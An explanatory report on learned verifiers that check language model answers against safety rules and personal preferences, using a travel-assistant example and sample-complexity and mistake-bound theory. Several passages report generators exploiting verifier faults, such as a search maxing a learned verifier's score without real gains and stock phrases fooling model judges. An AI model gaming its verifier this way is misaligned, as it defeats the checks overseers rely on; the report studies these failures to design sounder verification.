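# Learned verifiers for enforcing safety rules and personal preferences on language model answers

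## What a learned verifier is and how it acts on an answer

A learned verifier is a model trained on examples or feedback to judge whether a language model's answer is acceptable. Language models make mistakes, and developers can use a verifier to catch some of these mistakes before anyone acts on them. Much of the research concerns mathematics and code, where the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on who asks. *Online Learnability of Chain-of-Thought Verifiers* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, March 2026) proposed that learned verifiers can also "enforce safety constraints, and ensure alignment with personal preferences". Safety constraints are rules that every answer must satisfy, while personal preferences can vary from user to user.

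Suppose a company gives its staff a travel assistant and forbids fares above $2,000 on every itinerary. One traveller also refuses overnight flights, which her colleagues don't mind. The language model that drafts her itinerary is the generator. The verifier reads her request and the draft, and returns a verdict. It learned to do this from an oracle, the source of correct verdicts during training. In this example, the company's travel manager is the oracle for the fare rule, and the traveller is the oracle for her flight preference. The oracle is usually unavailable once the assistant is in use. Nobody wants to ask the travel manager about every draft, so the verifier checks the drafts instead.

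Balcan and colleagues use a similar example, a conference trip that should match the user's wishes about airlines and hotels, and they define the verifier over single steps. It is a function

$$h: X \times \Sigma^* \to \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}$$

that takes a problem from the set $X$ and a sequence of steps, each from the set $\Sigma$. It returns YES if the last step is acceptable given the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those earlier steps were fine. To check a whole itinerary, the system runs $h$ on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. It accepts if every verdict is YES, and otherwise reports where the first NO fell. Nothing in this definition requires progress: a plan made of harmless steps that never gets the traveller to Sydney would pass. Balcan and colleagues point out that this matters more for a mathematical proof than for checking that no action in a plan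 is unsafe. (Most of their paper consists of theorems about how many mistakes such a verifier makes while it learns.)

### The forms a verifier takes

The simplest verifier is a classifier that labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable. A reward model returns a score instead. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) treats the verifier's label as the definition of a correct answer and the reward model's score as a possibly noisy proxy for that label. To relate the two, a developer has to estimate from data the probability that an answer with a given score is acceptable.

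Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, because comparisons are easy to collect. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a rater who could not say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often say with confidence which of two answers is better. Training then adjusts the scores $r$ so that the modelled probability of the rater preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for request $x$,

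$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}},$$

fits the choices that raters made. Only the difference between the two scores appears here. Add 100 to every score for a given request and the fit is exactly as good as before, so the scale has no natural zero. Given two itineraries that both break the fare rule, a reward model will happily put one above the other. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) repairs this by giving raters an extra option, to reject every candidate, and fixing the score of that option at zero. An itinerary with a positive score is then one that raters would tend to prefer to no itinerary at all.

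A process reward model scores each step of an answer or of the reasoning behind it. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), a survey of verifier designs, describes the usual training method, in which annotators mark each step right or wrong and the model learns to predict those marks. Marking steps by hand is slow, so many developers automate it. They have a language model continue from a given step several times and count the step as correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer. This shortcut suits mathematics better than safety rules. An assistant could send a passport scan to an unvetted booking site at step three and still produce a cheap, permitted itinerary at step ten, and this method would label step three correct.

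A language model can also act as a verifier by writing a critique and a verdict in plain text. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) attributes the growing interest in these generative verifiers to their better generalization, and describes how developers trained them first on example critiques, then on pairs of better and worse judgments, and more recently by reinforcement learning. A developer can read the critique to see why the verifier rejected an itinerary. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a common way to get a score from such a model is to measure the probability that the first word of the critique is "Correct". That score is computed before the model writes any reasoning, so a developer who wants the critique to inform the verdict has to ask for the verdict last. Many systems skip the training and prompt a general-purpose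 model to act as judge. V and colleagues report that this often does worse than a fine-tuned verifier on reasoning benchmarks, and the only information such a judge has about this particular traveller is what the prompt contains.

The verifier can even be a short program. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts from a set of model outputs, each labelled, for example, as correct or incorrect. A language model writes a few candidate sets of Python functions, where each function tests one property of an output. The system then picks the most promising set and shows a language model examples of bad outputs that the set accepted and good outputs that it rejected. The model diagnoses the errors, another call proposes up to three revised sets, and the search continues for 20 rounds. Scoring favours sets that agree with the labels and have few functions, so the winning sets contain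 only one to six.

The measured gains are large but uneven. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report F1, a 0-to-100 measure of agreement with the labels that falls with wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. When GPT-5.4 wrote the functions for ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of multi-step function calls, F1 rose from 30.1 for the first draft to 85.1 after the search. That is the biggest gain they found, and they measured it on the same labelled outputs that had guided the search. On outputs from a different generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the first draft and the final version both scored 49.7. Other sets of functions transferred much better. The set that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for IFBench, a test of instruction following, scored 81.5 on the original generator's outputs and 79.5 on the new generator's. All the labels recorded correctness on a benchmark, so nobody has yet shown that the method can learn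 a company's rules or a traveller's preferences. The functions are deterministic, but a language model first extracts the fields they inspect, so a function that correctly compares a fare with $2,000 can still pass the wrong itinerary if the model misread the fare.

The labelled outputs probably matter a good deal. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 language models write checking programs from a task's instructions and environment, with no labelled outputs to learn from. The programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. Even GPT-6-astra, the best overall, reached just 67.4% on valid solutions, against 94.6% on invalid ones. Most of the wrong rejections that the team analysed came from programs that rejected everything. In a banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a list of permitted tools, left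 out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, and so rejected all nine valid solutions. A handful of labelled good answers would have exposed that, and wrongly rejected good answers are exactly what AutoPyVerifier shows its critic. (The two papers use different tasks, so their figures can't be subtracted to give the value of labels.)

A formal proof checker such as Lean differs from every verifier described so far because people write its rules in advance. The checker applies those rules mechanically, so a proof that passes does prove the statement as written. For this reason, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats proof checkers as free of false acceptances, and it adds that most domains have nothing comparable. Somebody could write the fare rule as code, but "nothing too exhausting" is harder to write that way.

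Fixed rules outside formal logic tend to reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule-based answer checker with a language-model judge on 500 answers to mathematics problems. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 right ones, including 0.028672 when the reference answer was the equal fraction 448/15625. The language-model judge accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones.

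### What a system can do with a verdict

The simplest use of a verdict is to block a rejected draft and give the user a refusal or an "I don't know" instead. This is called abstention. Deployed safety filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block answers.

A system can also resample, discarding the rejected draft and generating another until one passes. It then matters a lot what the system does if it runs out of tries. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) allowed up to ten attempts per problem and kept the last one if the verifier had accepted none. That rule is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but in the travel assistant it would send out an itinerary that the verifier had just rejected.

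The system can also choose among several drafts. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. A softer version picks at random but gives high-scoring answers better odds. Unless the developer sets a minimum score, both methods always return one of the drafts, so if all eight drafts break the fare rule, the user receives an itinerary that breaks it.

Balcan and colleagues use a verifier to guide the generator step by step. The generator proposes a step, and if the verifier rejects it, the system requests another until one passes. The system keeps that step and moves on to the next, or answers "I don't know" if it gets stuck. Catching errors early greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. A generator that gets each of ten steps right half the time produces a fully correct plan about once in a thousand attempts. With a perfect verifier at every step, it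 needs about two tries per step, or twenty in all.

The verifier can instead supply a reward during training. The developer adjusts the generator to write more of what the verifier scores highly, and the generator then answers users without the verifier. Faults in the verifier are a particular problem here because the generator may learn to exploit them, as Stroebl and colleagues warn. Some faults are easy to find. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites tests that replaced real solutions with a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. This raised the rate of wrong acceptances to 80.6% on average for Llama-3-70B as judge, and to 14.6% for GPT-4o.

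In a lighter arrangement, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka gave GPT-4.1 their learned functions as tools and encouraged it to run at least one on a draft before answering. GPT-4.1 still chose the final answer and could disregard what the functions returned. Its accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 17.0 percentage points.

So only the arrangements that can end with no answer enforce anything at the moment of answering. Blocking qualifies, as do resampling and step-by-step steering if the system abstains when nothing passes, and best-of-n if there is a minimum score. A training reward or an optional tool may well make violations rarer, but the system can still send an answer the verifier would reject. Even enforcement guarantees only that the verifier has accepted any answer the user receives.

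### From error rates to released answers

A verifier makes a soundness error when it accepts something it should have rejected, such as a $2,400 fare, and a completeness error when it rejects something it should have accepted, such as a $900 daytime flight. Balcan and colleagues use the same terms for verifiers that locate the first faulty step in an answer. Naming a step after the actual first fault is a soundness error, and naming one before it is a completeness error. They consider soundness errors more serious in high-stakes uses, since an over-strict verdict often leads only to another draft.

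It is tempting to read a verifier's soundness error rate as the rate at which users receive bad answers. It isn't. Write $b$ for the share of drafts that are bad, $s$ for the share of bad drafts the verifier accepts, and $c$ for the share of good drafts it rejects. The share of released answers that are bad is

$$\frac{b\,s}{b\,s+(1-b)(1-c)}.$$

The numerator counts bad drafts that get through, and the denominator counts everything that gets through. (Lu and colleagues use the complement of this quantity, the verifier's precision, and show that resampling until acceptance converges to it.) Take a verifier that accepts 5% of bad drafts and rejects 2% of good ones:

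| Drafts that are bad | Drafts the verifier accepts | Released answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.7% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 14.3% | 31% |
| 99% | 5.9% | 83% |

The verifier is the same in every row. It multiplies the odds that an answer is bad by $s/(1-c)$, here about one twentieth. Odds of 1 to 9 fall to about 1 to 180, but odds of 9 to 1 fall only to a bit under 1 to 2, so nearly a third of released answers are still bad.

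A strict verifier can still release many bad answers when most drafts are bad. *Checking the Checkers* cites a reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of right ones. With those rates and 90% bad drafts, the formula gives about 23% bad answers among those released. Published error rates may need converting before they go into the formula. The same review gives 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for a language-model judge, which are the 168 and 81 errors from the comparison above divided by all 500 answers. The formula needs false positives as a share of wrong answers and false negatives as a share of right answers, and both of those rates are higher.

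The proportion of bad drafts also affects how many of the rejected drafts are actually bad. If only 2% of drafts are bad, the verifier in the table rejects about as many good drafts as bad ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, shows that when about 2% of citations are invented, one in every six to ten citations the best tools flag is actually invented.

Real requests vary in difficulty, so blocking and resampling release different shares of bad answers. Suppose half the requests are easy, with 10% bad drafts, and half are hard, with 90%. Under blocking, most hard requests go unanswered, and 4.9% of released answers are bad. If the system instead resamples until a draft passes, every hard request eventually gets an answer, and the bad share rises to 16%. The share rises because the extra answers are mostly to hard requests, where an accepted draft is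 more likely to be bad.

Stroebl and colleagues measured something close to this in programming. They used a benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the verifier and a much fuller set of hidden tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. Weaker generators had more wrong programs among those that passed, and many of these generators could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each wrong program that the verifier accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero for some weak generators.

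The table also idealizes by holding $s$ and $c$ fixed while the generator changes. In tests by Lu and colleagues, models that were better at solving problems were more likely, as verifiers, to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by models from the same family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. A company that replaces the model behind its travel assistant would therefore have to measure its verifier's error rates again, even if it didn't change the verifier.

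## Learning a verifier from a fixed set of labelled examples

Developers must train a verifier before they can measure its error rates, and labelled examples cost money. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) works out how many examples a developer needs when collecting them all in advance and training once. The paper is about reasoning, mostly proofs and puzzles. This report applies its theorems to fare rules and flight preferences, which the paper itself does not do.

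The verifier checks a draft step by step. In the basic setting, the oracle labels each training draft either as correct throughout or with the position of its first faulty step. For example, if the first fault in a six-step itinerary is an unvetted booking site at step four, the label is 4. A learned verifier handles this draft correctly only if it answers YES on steps one to three and NO on step four. Its verdicts on steps five and six don't count, since those steps build on a faulty one.

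Balcan and colleagues set three goals, which differ in the data they need as well as in what they promise. With the error rate set at 1%, they come to this:

| Verifier | What the developer collects | What the verifier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Random drafts, each labelled with its first faulty step | Judge at least 99% of new drafts from the same source correctly |
| Trustable | Random problems, each with all of its few correct solutions | On at least 99% of new problems, accept every correct solution and reject everything else |
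| Always-sound | Random problems, each with one random correct solution | Accept no faulty solution, and accept most correct ones on at least 99% of new problems |

(The paper treats the last as a variant of the trustable verifier. "Always-sound" is a plainer name for it.)

### The cost of a simple verifier

The theory behind these goals is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". It assumes that training examples and later cases come independently from the same source, which can be anything as long as it stays fixed. The learner has a class $H$ of candidate verifiers. Under realizability, the assumption that one candidate agrees with the oracle every time, the algorithm for a simple verifier is easy to state: pick any candidate that makes no mistake on the training examples. "Approximately correct" means that the chosen verifier errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new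 drafts. "Probably" means that this holds except with probability $\delta$, which covers the bad luck of an unrepresentative training set. The number of examples that suffices is

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With $2^{20}$ candidates (a bit over a million), 1% error and 95% confidence, $\ln|H|$ is 13.86 and $\ln 20$ is 3.00. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives about 1,700 examples.

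A set of 1,700 random examples can be enough to rule out the inaccurate verifiers among a million candidates. A candidate that errs on more than 1% of drafts has less than a 99% chance of judging one random example correctly, and so less than one chance in 20 million of judging all 1,700 correctly. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any such candidate makes no mistakes stays below 5%. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 70 to the number of examples needed, whereas cutting the permitted error to 0.1% multiplies it by ten.

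The number of examples needed depends heavily on which rules are allowed as candidates. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, applies the same formula to rules over 30 yes-or-no properties. If every rule is a conjunction, such as "refundable and not overnight", there are about 206 trillion candidates, and 752 examples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence. If the rule can be any function of the 30 properties, the formula requires almost 15 billion examples.

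Counting candidates stops working when a rule has a continuous setting, such as a fare limit that could be any amount. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) instead measures how flexible a class of verifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of cases that verifiers in the class can label in every possible pattern of yes and no. Fare limits, for example, have dimension 1, because some limit accepts a $500 fare and some limit rejects it, but no limit accepts $900 while rejecting $500. For simple verifiers, the required number of examples grows in proportion to the VC dimension times the logarithm of the longest draft's length, so long plans require only slightly more examples than short ones.

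These formulas are poor at predicting how many labels a large neural network needs. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, suggest treating the logarithm of the class size as roughly the number of parameters times 32 bits. For a verifier with a billion parameters and 1% error, that gives 2.2 trillion labelled drafts, far more than anyone uses to fine-tune a verifier. The bound does not account for what a pretrained network has already learned. It is more useful for choosing one verifier from a short list of ready-made language models, which is one of the examples Balcan and colleagues give. With 20 models to choose from, about 600 labelled drafts would be enough, provided one of the 20 is perfect.

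### Asking again until something passes

A simple verifier can meet its guarantee of at most 1% error and still be useless as a safety check. The error rate counts both bad drafts accepted and good drafts rejected, across the usual distribution of drafts. If only 1% of those drafts are bad, a verifier that accepts everything meets the guarantee.

Balcan and colleagues give a different warning, that the simple verifier is not secure under adaptive use. A generator told that its draft failed at step four will naturally replace that step and keep trying until a draft passes. They give two reasons why that draft may be wrong.

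The more attempts the generator gets, the more likely the verifier is to accept a bad draft. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of bad drafts, and the generator writes only bad drafts for some awkward request. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one bad draft has passed is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

The other reason is distribution shift. The guarantee covers only drafts from the training distribution. A draft that the generator has edited in response to a rejection comes from a different distribution, and the verifier could accept every such draft without contradicting the theorem. Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's own feedback may cause this shift.

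*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports how quickly a search can exploit a fixed learned verifier of computer programs. At each step, the search proposed 16 changes to a program and moved to the one with the highest score. It ran for 250 steps on each of 40 tasks. The search reached the maximum score within about 15 steps, or about 240 proposals, but the true reward then stayed flat at 0.178. The same search against a sound verifier reached a true reward of 0.869. The search was deliberately hostile and could see scores, so a generator that receives only yes or no would probably need more attempts to exploit the verifier.

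Training a model against a verifier creates the same pressure more slowly. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes how training moves a robot's behaviour towards cases the verifier gets wrong, so a one-time correction stops working after the next round of training.

### Teaching from every correct solution

Richer training data lets the trustable verifier handle retries. For each training problem, a "gold standard reasoner" supplies every correct solution, and the theory assumes there are at most $k$ of them, where $k$ is small. The developer arranges these solutions as a tree that branches wherever they differ. At each point in the tree, every possible next step that isn't in the tree becomes a negative example.

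Suppose a company has approved exactly two itineraries for a Sydney conference, with the same flight and different hotels. The tree starts with that flight and then splits into the two hotels. Booking any other flight at the start, or any third hotel after the approved flight, is a negative example that nobody has to label by hand.

The learner again picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the examples, and the same formula applies, except that it now counts problems. With the earlier numbers, the developer needs about 1,700 problems, each with its complete set of solutions. On at least 99% of new problems from the same source, the verifier then accepts the gold-standard solutions and rejects every other sequence of steps, however strange. This works because a faulty solution has to leave the tree somewhere, and the point where it first leaves is already among the negative examples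 for that problem. So a candidate that gets all of a problem's examples right accepts no faulty solution to that problem, however many times a generator tries.

This property is so strong that, with one gold solution per problem and a short list of possible steps, a system can use the verifier to write the solution by checking every possible step at each point. Balcan and colleagues note that learning such a verifier is equivalent to learning a generator.

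The construction also assumes a finite set of possible steps. This is not a problem for a menu of flights, but a step of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{94}$ possible forms. The required number of training problems increases only slightly, because the VC version of the bound depends only on the logarithm of that figure. But checking a candidate against all those negative examples is infeasible, so a developer working in free text would have to check a sample of them and would lose the strict guarantee.

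The trustable verifier handles distribution shift in the solutions but not in the problems, as Balcan and colleagues acknowledge. A verifier trained on conference trips has no guarantee for a family relocation or a medical evacuation. Even among familiar problems, up to 1% may have gaps. This is a modest loss in mathematics, where people don't usually choose problems to fool the verifier. In safety it could be a serious one, because a user who wants a forbidden answer can keep rewording the request until the verifier handles it badly.

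### Why learning from good answers alone is expensive

Often nobody can list every correct solution. Joshi and colleagues call the set of fully correct solutions to an olympiad problem "unfathomably large", because solutions can differ in wording and punctuation as well as ideas. To train the always-sound verifier, the developer collects only one random correct solution per problem and no faulty ones.

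The learning algorithm keeps every candidate that accepts all the training solutions, and the resulting verifier accepts a new draft only if all the remaining candidates accept it. Under realizability, the perfect candidate is always among them, so the verifier rejects every faulty draft, even on kinds of problems that never appeared in training. On unfamiliar problems, it errs by rejecting correct drafts.

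So soundness comes free, and all the training data goes into removing candidates that would veto good answers. With $\eta$ as the share of correct solutions that the verifier may reject on a typical problem, the proof by Balcan and colleagues gives a sufficient number of examples:

$$m = \frac{1}{\eta\,\varepsilon}\left(|H|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The upper bound now depends on the class size itself instead of its logarithm. For the same million candidates, if the verifier may fail on 1% of problems and reject half of the correct solutions, the bound is about 145 million examples. A cleverer algorithm might need fewer, but Balcan and colleagues also prove that for some classes no algorithm can succeed with a quarter of the class size, here about 262,000 examples.

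Their proof can be restated with 1,048,576 booking sites, exactly one of which steals card details. Each candidate verifier forbids one site and allows the rest. The training data consists of bookings that went well, each of which shows at most one site to be safe. After 262,144 bookings, at least three quarters of the sites remain untested, including the bad one. A verifier that has to accept half of all good bookings must accept about 262,000 of these untested sites, and the chance that the bad site is among those it accepts is at least one in three.

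A simple verifier avoids this problem because its task is easier and its data includes bad drafts. If fewer than 1% of drafts use the bad site, the verifier can accept every draft and still meet its target. If more do, a labelled bad draft will probably appear within the first few hundred examples, and that one draft is enough to identify the site.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found a similar divide in a more abstract setting. Their detector receives an endless stream of true statements and must eventually settle on whether a language model ever produces a false one. This is impossible for most collections of possible truths, however long the stream runs. It becomes possible for every countable collection if the stream also contains false statements labelled as false. The theorem supports the value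 of labelled bad answers but doesn't give the number of examples needed.

The need for so many examples is specific to verification. Joshi and colleagues studied a learner that also sees one correct answer per question but only has to produce one good answer. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the class size. In the booking example, a travel assistant can keep using a site that worked before, while a verifier has to judge sites that other people chose.

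Some rules need fewer examples because of their form. Suppose there are 20 possible actions and a rule permits some subset of them. That again makes $2^{20}$ candidates, but each good example that contains a new action eliminates the half of the remaining candidates that forbid it, whereas a good booking in the previous example eliminated only one. The bound falls to roughly $(20+3)/(\eta\,\varepsilon)$, or about 4,600 examples with the same settings, up to a constant factor. Balcan and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for every class that is "intersection-closed", which means that accepting only what two of its verifiers both accept always gives another verifier in the class.

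### A gold standard for a rule and for a taste

The company's $2,000 fare rule is of this less demanding kind. The cautious algorithm accepts fares up to the highest in the approved itineraries it was trained on. If that was $1,850, it will wrongly reject a $1,900 fare, but it will never accept a $2,400 one. Lists of permitted tools or vendors work the same way.

Most safety rules are harder to express this way. A rule against helping with fraud permits a practically endless variety of answers, so no gold standard could list every acceptable answer to a request. The travel manager can judge any itinerary, but she can't write out all the ones she would approve. A company could shorten the list by allowing only two itineraries per trip or a fixed script for each customer complaint. The trustable verifier would then reject a cheap, safe itinerary because nobody had approved it in advance. That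 may be acceptable for bank transfers, which have few legitimate procedures, but it would rule out nearly everything a general assistant is meant to do.

The remaining option is to collect labelled violations and train a simple verifier, but this leaves the problem of retries unsolved. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the verifier on drafts from its own interaction with the generator. The paper also shows that a small set of gold solutions per problem can replace the human expert in that training, but this again requires the complete set.

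The user's own choices are the obvious gold standard for a personal taste. But a past booking, for example, gives only one acceptable answer to one request, with no record of what the traveller would have refused. The always-sound verifier learns from this kind of data, but one person supplies very little of it.

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to airlines, that shows how little such records can reveal. Three airlines, A, B and C, fly every route. Either the traveller accepts A on every route, plus one of the other two depending on the route, or she accepts B and C everywhere and never A. If her past bookings include only B and C, no number of them is enough to learn to pick an acceptable airline for each new route. The logarithmic result of Joshi and colleagues doesn't apply because the number of possible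 route patterns is infinite. But the assistant only needs to ask whether she would accept A. If she would, it can always book A; otherwise, it can always book B. A system can therefore learn more about someone's taste by asking about one well-chosen option than from a long purchase history.

With yes-or-no answers, the simple verifier applies again, but 1,700 answers are too many to ask of one person. A short list of possible tastes reduces that number. If five yes-or-no traits describe every traveller, there are 32 candidates, and 130 labelled itineraries give 5% error with 95% confidence. But that figure assumes realizability, which fails when people change their minds or care about things that aren't on the list. Balcan and colleagues also cover the case where no candidate is perfect. With the constants from their proof, this case requires about 5,700 labels instead of 130, and the verifier's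 error is only guaranteed to be within five percentage points of the best candidate's.

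## Learning a verifier while it steers the model

A verifier that steers a generator changes the drafts it will have to judge. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects a flight on the traveller's usual airline. The generator tries a second airline, then a budget carrier, then a charter company that appears nowhere in the training data. A verifier that accepted the first flight would never have had to judge the charter company. A developer therefore can't collect the right training set before the verifier exists.

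Balcan and colleagues built the theory in *Online Learnability of Chain-of-Thought Verifiers* (2026) around this feedback loop. The theory allows drafts from any source, including an adversary. The paper contains no experiments, so the numbers below for booking sites and vendors are worked examples of its theorems.

### The online protocol

In each round of learning, the learner (the algorithm that updates the verifier) receives a request and a draft, and predicts the position $\hat{y}$ of the first faulty step, or $\hat{y} = \infty$ if it finds no fault. The oracle then reveals the true position $y$. As before, a late prediction, $\hat{y} > y$, is a soundness mistake, and an early one, $\hat{y} < y$, is a completeness mistake. Predicting $\infty$ for a faulty draft counts as late.

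Locating a fault in a plan can be much harder than detecting that there is one. Suppose the only correct plan is an unknown sequence of 20 two-way choices. A learner that only has to accept or reject whole plans can reject every plan until it wrongly rejects the correct one. That mistake reveals the whole sequence, so the learner makes at most one. If it also has to name the first faulty step, an adversary can force about ten mistakes.

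The adversary may choose each draft after seeing all the earlier predictions. The only restriction, called realizability, is that some candidate in the class $H$ must agree with every verdict the oracle gives. An error rate means little when drafts can come from anywhere, so the theory limits the total number of mistakes over an unlimited run. This limit covers every such adversary, including a generator that adapts to rejections.

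To steer a generator, the verifier has to judge unfinished drafts. The learner sees a correct beginning plus one new step, and answers YES or NO. Balcan and colleagues prove that this task has the same mistake limits as finding the first fault in a whole draft, provided there is some step that every candidate verifier rejects. A step-by-step verifier can check a whole draft by stopping at its first NO. Conversely, a learner that checks whole drafts can judge a new step by filling the rest of the draft with the step that every candidate rejects. The first fault then falls in the filler exactly when the new step is acceptable. The mistake limit therefore does not grow with the length of the draft.

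### The price of never accepting a bad step

The earlier example of a booking site that steals card details now has 1,024 sites and 1,024 candidate verifiers, each forbidding a different site.

An always-sound learner rejects each site the first time it appears, and each correction from the travel manager eliminates only one candidate. In the worst case, the learner wrongly rejects all 1,023 good sites. Balcan and colleagues prove that no always-sound algorithm can guarantee fewer wrong rejections.

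If the learner is allowed one soundness error, it can accept every unfamiliar site. Accepting a good site is not a mistake, and if the learner accepts the bad site, the oracle's correction identifies it permanently. The learner therefore makes at most one mistake of any kind, compared with 1,023 before.

That one mistake does more harm in live use, where it leaks somebody's card details, than in training, where the travel manager is reading a draft that nobody has booked and only has to make one correction.

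If the developer doesn't care which kind of mistake occurs, a majority vote works for any class. The learner accepts a step when most of the remaining candidate verifiers accept it, and after each mistake it discards the candidates that were wrong. This removes at least half of the remaining candidates each time, so a learner that starts with 1,024 makes at most ten mistakes.

### Measuring the trade-off with a mistake tree

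Balcan and colleagues treat the permitted number of soundness mistakes as a budget, $k$, and ask how many mistakes of both kinds the learner must then expect. The answer is a quantity they call the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension. (Nick Littlestone introduced the original dimension, which treats all mistakes alike, in 1988.)

The definition uses a tree that lays out an adversary's plan. Each branching point holds a step for the learner to judge and has two outgoing edges, labelled NO and YES. After the learner answers, the adversary announces the opposite as the truth, so the learner makes a mistake at every branching point. Following a NO edge means the learner wrongly accepted the step, and following a YES edge means it wrongly rejected it. The adversary's announcements must respect realizability, so the labels along each path from the root to a leaf have to match the verdicts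 of some candidate in $H$.

A tree is $(k,m)$-difficult if every path with at most $k$ NO edges has at least $m$ edges in total. The dimension, $\text{SC-Ldim}(H,k)$, is the largest $m$ for which such a tree exists.

In an example with four booking sites, the adversary first asks about site A. If the learner rejects it, the adversary announces that A was fine and does the same with B and then C. This path of three YES edges matches the candidate that forbids D. It is the only path without a NO edge, so the tree is $(0,3)$-difficult, and the adversary can make an always-sound learner err three times. But a learner allowed one soundness error can accept A. If the adversary then announces that A is the thief, the game ends after one mistake, so the tree is only $(1,1)$-difficult.

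The main theorem gives matching bounds. If $\text{SC-Ldim}(H,k)=m$, some algorithm makes at most $k$ soundness mistakes and at most $m$ mistakes overall, and an adversary can force $m$ mistakes on any deterministic algorithm that keeps to the budget. For each doubtful step, the optimal algorithm considers what would follow if its answer were wrong. If it wrongly rejects the step, only the candidates that accept the step remain, and the budget is still $k$. If it wrongly accepts the step, only the candidates that reject it remain, and the budget falls to $k-1$. The algorithm computes the dimension for each case and chooses the answer that would leave the smaller one, rejecting if they tie. Once the budget is zero, it rejects any step that a remaining candidate rejects.

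Different paths need different candidates, so a small class can't support a large tree. Counting the paths shows that a $(k,m)$-difficult tree needs at least

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{m}{i}$$

candidates. For a class of 1,024, this caps the number of mistakes as follows:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 |
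| 5 or more | 10 |

The first permitted error reduces wrong rejections the most. In the booking-site example, they fall from 1,023 to 1, which is below the table's cap, but a fare limit that could be any of 1,024 amounts reaches the cap in every row. With no permitted errors, the adversary can offer fares that rise one dollar at a time, and the always-sound learner wrongly rejects each of them. With one permitted error, the optimal learner accepts a fare slightly above the highest approved one and rejects a fare far above it. If the slightly higher fare turns out to be over the limit, only a few possible limits remain, and if the much higher fare turns out to be within it, the learner has ruled out many.

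Fare limits were among the easiest rules to learn from random examples, but they are hard to learn when an adversary chooses the examples. Random approved itineraries soon include one near the limit, while an adversary has no reason to show one. Fare limits are intersection-closed, and their trade-off is as steep as the table allows. This contradicts Balcan and colleagues' description of intersection-closed classes as having a flat trade-off, in which the always-sound learner makes as few mistakes as any other. Their description does hold for lists of permitted tools. With 20 tools, the always-sound learner makes at most 20 wrong rejections, and accepting bad tools would not lower the total number of mistakes.

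Rules can also have separate parts. Suppose a plan has ten kinds of step, each with its own 1,024 options, exactly one of which is bad. An always-sound learner may make 10,230 wrong rejections. Each permitted soundness error lowers the maximum number of mistakes by 1,022, so a learner permitted ten makes at most ten mistakes in total. For some infinite classes, the number of wrong rejections can be unlimited. Balcan and colleagues analyse one in which the verifier has to learn an unknown direction in space. In ten dimensions, a learner allowed eight soundness errors may make unlimited wrong rejections, but one allowed nine makes at most nine mistakes in total.

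### Putting a cost on each error

A developer may find it easier to say how bad a wrong acceptance is than to choose how many to permit. Balcan and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which each soundness mistake costs $\gamma_s$ and each completeness mistake costs $\gamma_c$. The tree stays the same, except that its edges carry these costs. The weighted dimension $W(H)$ is the total cost that an adversary can force, and it satisfies

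$$W(H)=\sup_z\ \min\{\gamma_s+W(H_{z,\text{NO}}),\ \ \gamma_c+W(H_{z,\text{YES}})\}.$$

Here $H_{z,\text{NO}}$ contains the candidates that reject step $z$, and $H_{z,\text{YES}}$ contains those that accept it. Among the steps on which candidates disagree, the adversary picks the one that is worst for the learner. The learner then picks the answer that would bring the smaller total penalty if wrong, including any penalties from later steps.

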